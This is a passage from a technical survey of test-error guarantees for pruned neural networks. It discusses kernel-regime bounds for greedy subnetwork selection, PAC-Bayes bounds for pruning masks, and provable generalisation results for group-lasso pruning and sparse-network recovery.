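Wolfe and colleagues also suggest using the 2019 theorem of Arora and colleagues, which bounds the test error of a very wide network in terms of the distance $B=\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$ that its weights travel during training. Extending the theorem to a subnetwork requires accounting for the choice of neurons, their new output weights and any fine-tuning.

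The choice of subnetwork is the easiest part to account for. The initial weights do not depend on the data, so the $N^k$ possible lists of neuron indices are fixed in advance, even though training later changes the neurons. We can apply a bound to each list with failure probability $\delta/N^k$. For the MNIST sizes, this adds about 0.14 to the gap, as in the easy case.

Selection also multiplies the output weight of a neuron chosen $c$ times by $cN/k$, which is 100 in the example if $c=1$. For a given distance moved, keeping $k$ neurons once each raises the complexity by a factor of $\sqrt{N/k}=10$. If all neurons moved equally far, the combined distance moved by the kept neurons is a tenth of the full network's, which cancels this increase. But selection may favour neurons that moved unusually far, so a proof would need to limit how far each neuron moves.

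The training loss is a bigger problem, because $D$ is so large in the kernel regime that the $1/k$ guarantee is useless. The neurons' initial outputs nearly cancel across the full network, but they may not cancel in a subnetwork, where they can outweigh what the neurons learned.

One way around this may be to create the neurons in pairs with identical input weights and opposite output weights, and to select whole pairs. Each pair then starts with an output of zero, so its output after training contains only the learned part. For inputs of length 1, the mean squared output of the pairs is at most $B^2$. If the dense network fits the training data exactly, the averaging argument for greedy selection then gives a training error of at most $B^2/k$ after $k$ selections.

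Even if someone proved the limit on each neuron's movement, the resulting bound could be weak. If $B^2=1{,}000$ and there are 50,000 examples, the main term for the dense network is 0.2. Selecting from 10,000 pairs would add at least 0.85, even at the best $k$, which would make the bound vacuous.

Fine-tuning moves the remaining neurons again, and with only 200 of them, the kernel theory no longer predicts how far. We could measure the distance after fine-tuning and use it in a bound, but that bound would depend on the finished subnetwork, so it would not be a guarantee made before training.

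### PAC-Bayes bounds for masks and movement

PAC-Bayes bounds can account for both which weights are kept and how far they move from initialisation. *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2022) uses a prior under which each weight is zero with probability $1-q$ and otherwise follows a Gaussian centred on its initial value. For a given mask, each removed weight adds $\ln\frac1{1-q}$ to the divergence, and each kept weight adds $\ln\frac1q$ plus the same precision and movement terms as in Dziugaite and Roy's bound. Removed weights add no movement term, whereas an ordinary Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights would treat setting a weight to zero as moving it there from its initial value.

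Sakamoto and Sato use the bound to explain differences between subnetworks and do not report a certified test error. They pruned ResNet20 to 10% of its weights with different learning rates, then plotted the divergence against the training loss. The subnetworks formed three separate groups: successful lottery tickets, those trained at too high a learning rate, and those barely trained. A Gaussian prior centred on zero did not explain the test accuracies as well. Penalising distance from the initial weights let iterative pruning find good tickets at a learning rate where it otherwise failed.

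The bound would be a weak guarantee of test performance because a mask over individual weights adds a lot to the divergence. ResNet20 has about 270,000 weights, and a mask that keeps a tenth of them adds about 88,000. With 50,000 training examples and no training errors, even the tighter form of the PAC-Bayes bound on test error would be 83%, compared with 90% for random guessing, and accounting for the weights' movement would raise it further.

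A mask over whole neurons adds much less to the complexity term, only about 1,120 for choosing 200 neurons out of 20,000. In Dziugaite and Roy's 600-neuron MNIST network, movement and precision together add about 0.01 per weight. At that rate, the subnetwork's 157,000 weights would add about 1,570, and the allowance for the gap would be 16 percentage points. This approach also handles reweighting and fine-tuning, because the prior can include the number of times each neuron is chosen and the movement term can use the final weights.

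The 16 points are an estimate, because nobody has measured how much noise such a subnetwork tolerates. With fewer neurons and larger output weights, an error in one weight could matter more. Evidence from other kinds of pruning is mixed. Hayou, He and Dziugaite (2021), in *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning*, found that a ResNet20 with 90% of its weights removed tolerated more noise than the full network. But Sakamoto and Sato found that lottery tickets trained at a low learning rate were in sharper minima than subnetworks trained at a high one, meaning that small changes to their weights raised the loss more.

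Hayou and colleagues also report informative bounds for pruned networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They learn the prior on part of the data, typically 40–80%, and compute the bound on the rest. Their bounds are therefore open to the usual objection to learned priors. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) says that on tasks like CIFAR-10, using a learned prior becomes equivalent to a train-test split.

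### Test-error guarantees for other kinds of pruning

Some theorems guarantee low test error for a pruned or sparse network trained by a specified algorithm, but none covers greedy forward selection. The closest is in *Greedy Pruning with Group Lasso Provably Generalizes for Matrix Sensing* (Rajaraman, Devvrit and colleagues, 2023), which studies training, pruning and fine-tuning in a model closely related to a two-layer network with squared activations. Each column of a matrix $U$ acts as one neuron's weight vector. An unknown matrix $U_\star$ with $k$ columns generates the labels, with added noise, and the learner starts with $N$ columns.

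During training, a penalty on the total length of the columns makes the large ones nearly perpendicular. Since the target has rank $k$, only $k$ columns can then be large, and removing the short ones leaves exactly $k$. After fine-tuning, the error satisfies

$$\|UU^\top-U_\star U_\star^\top\|_F\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{kd}{n}},$$

for a fixed noise level and a target whose singular values are not too small. The squared error on the left is the test loss, up to a constant. Training loss controls it because the theorem assumes enough data for the two to be close for all low-rank matrices, which is a form of uniform convergence. Without pruning, the known guarantee has $N$ in place of $k$.

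The penalty is essential to this argument. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that without it, gradient descent from a small random start can spread even a single true neuron over many columns of almost equal length, so there is no obvious set of columns to remove. Their sample requirement is also large, with a term of order $dN^2k^5$, or about 1.9 million for $d=N=20$ and $k=3$, ignoring constants. In their experiment with these sizes, 100 noiseless measurements were enough for pruning to reduce the final error by about a factor of ten.

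Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, bound approximation, estimation and optimisation error in one analysis of a deep network. Before training, they randomly choose a fixed number of incoming connections for each neuron beyond the first hidden layer and remove the others. As in the theorems of Yang and colleagues, the mask does not depend on the data, so the choice costs nothing in the bound. If the target has about $p$ derivatives, the expected squared error is of order

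$$n^{-\frac{2p}{2p+d}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. If the inputs lie close enough to a surface of lower dimension, that dimension replaces $d$.

For one input, $p=1$ and two hidden layers, the theorem requires the width to grow faster than $n^{522}$. Kohler and colleagues used 2,000 neurons per layer in their simulations. With 100 examples at the higher of two noise levels, their network had a median squared error of 0.0086, compared with 0.0136 for an ordinary network with three hidden layers and 0.0076 for a smoothing spline, a standard method for one-dimensional regression.

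Other results, such as Zhang and colleagues' theorem on lottery tickets, assume that a sparse network generated the labels and prove that an algorithm recovers that network. *Non-Convex Optimizations for Machine Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2023) explains the benefit of a good mask partly by showing that it enlarges the region around the true weights where the training loss is convex.

That theorem starts from a good mask, whereas *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025) gives an algorithm that also recovers which weights are nonzero. The algorithm repeatedly takes a gradient step and sets all but the largest weights to zero, without first training a dense network. Exact recovery implies zero test loss, but the recovery theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and labels without noise. One of its conditions can hold only if the number of training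 examples $n$ exceeds the fourth power of the number of nonzero weights, so 50,000 examples allow at most 14 nonzero weights in the whole network.
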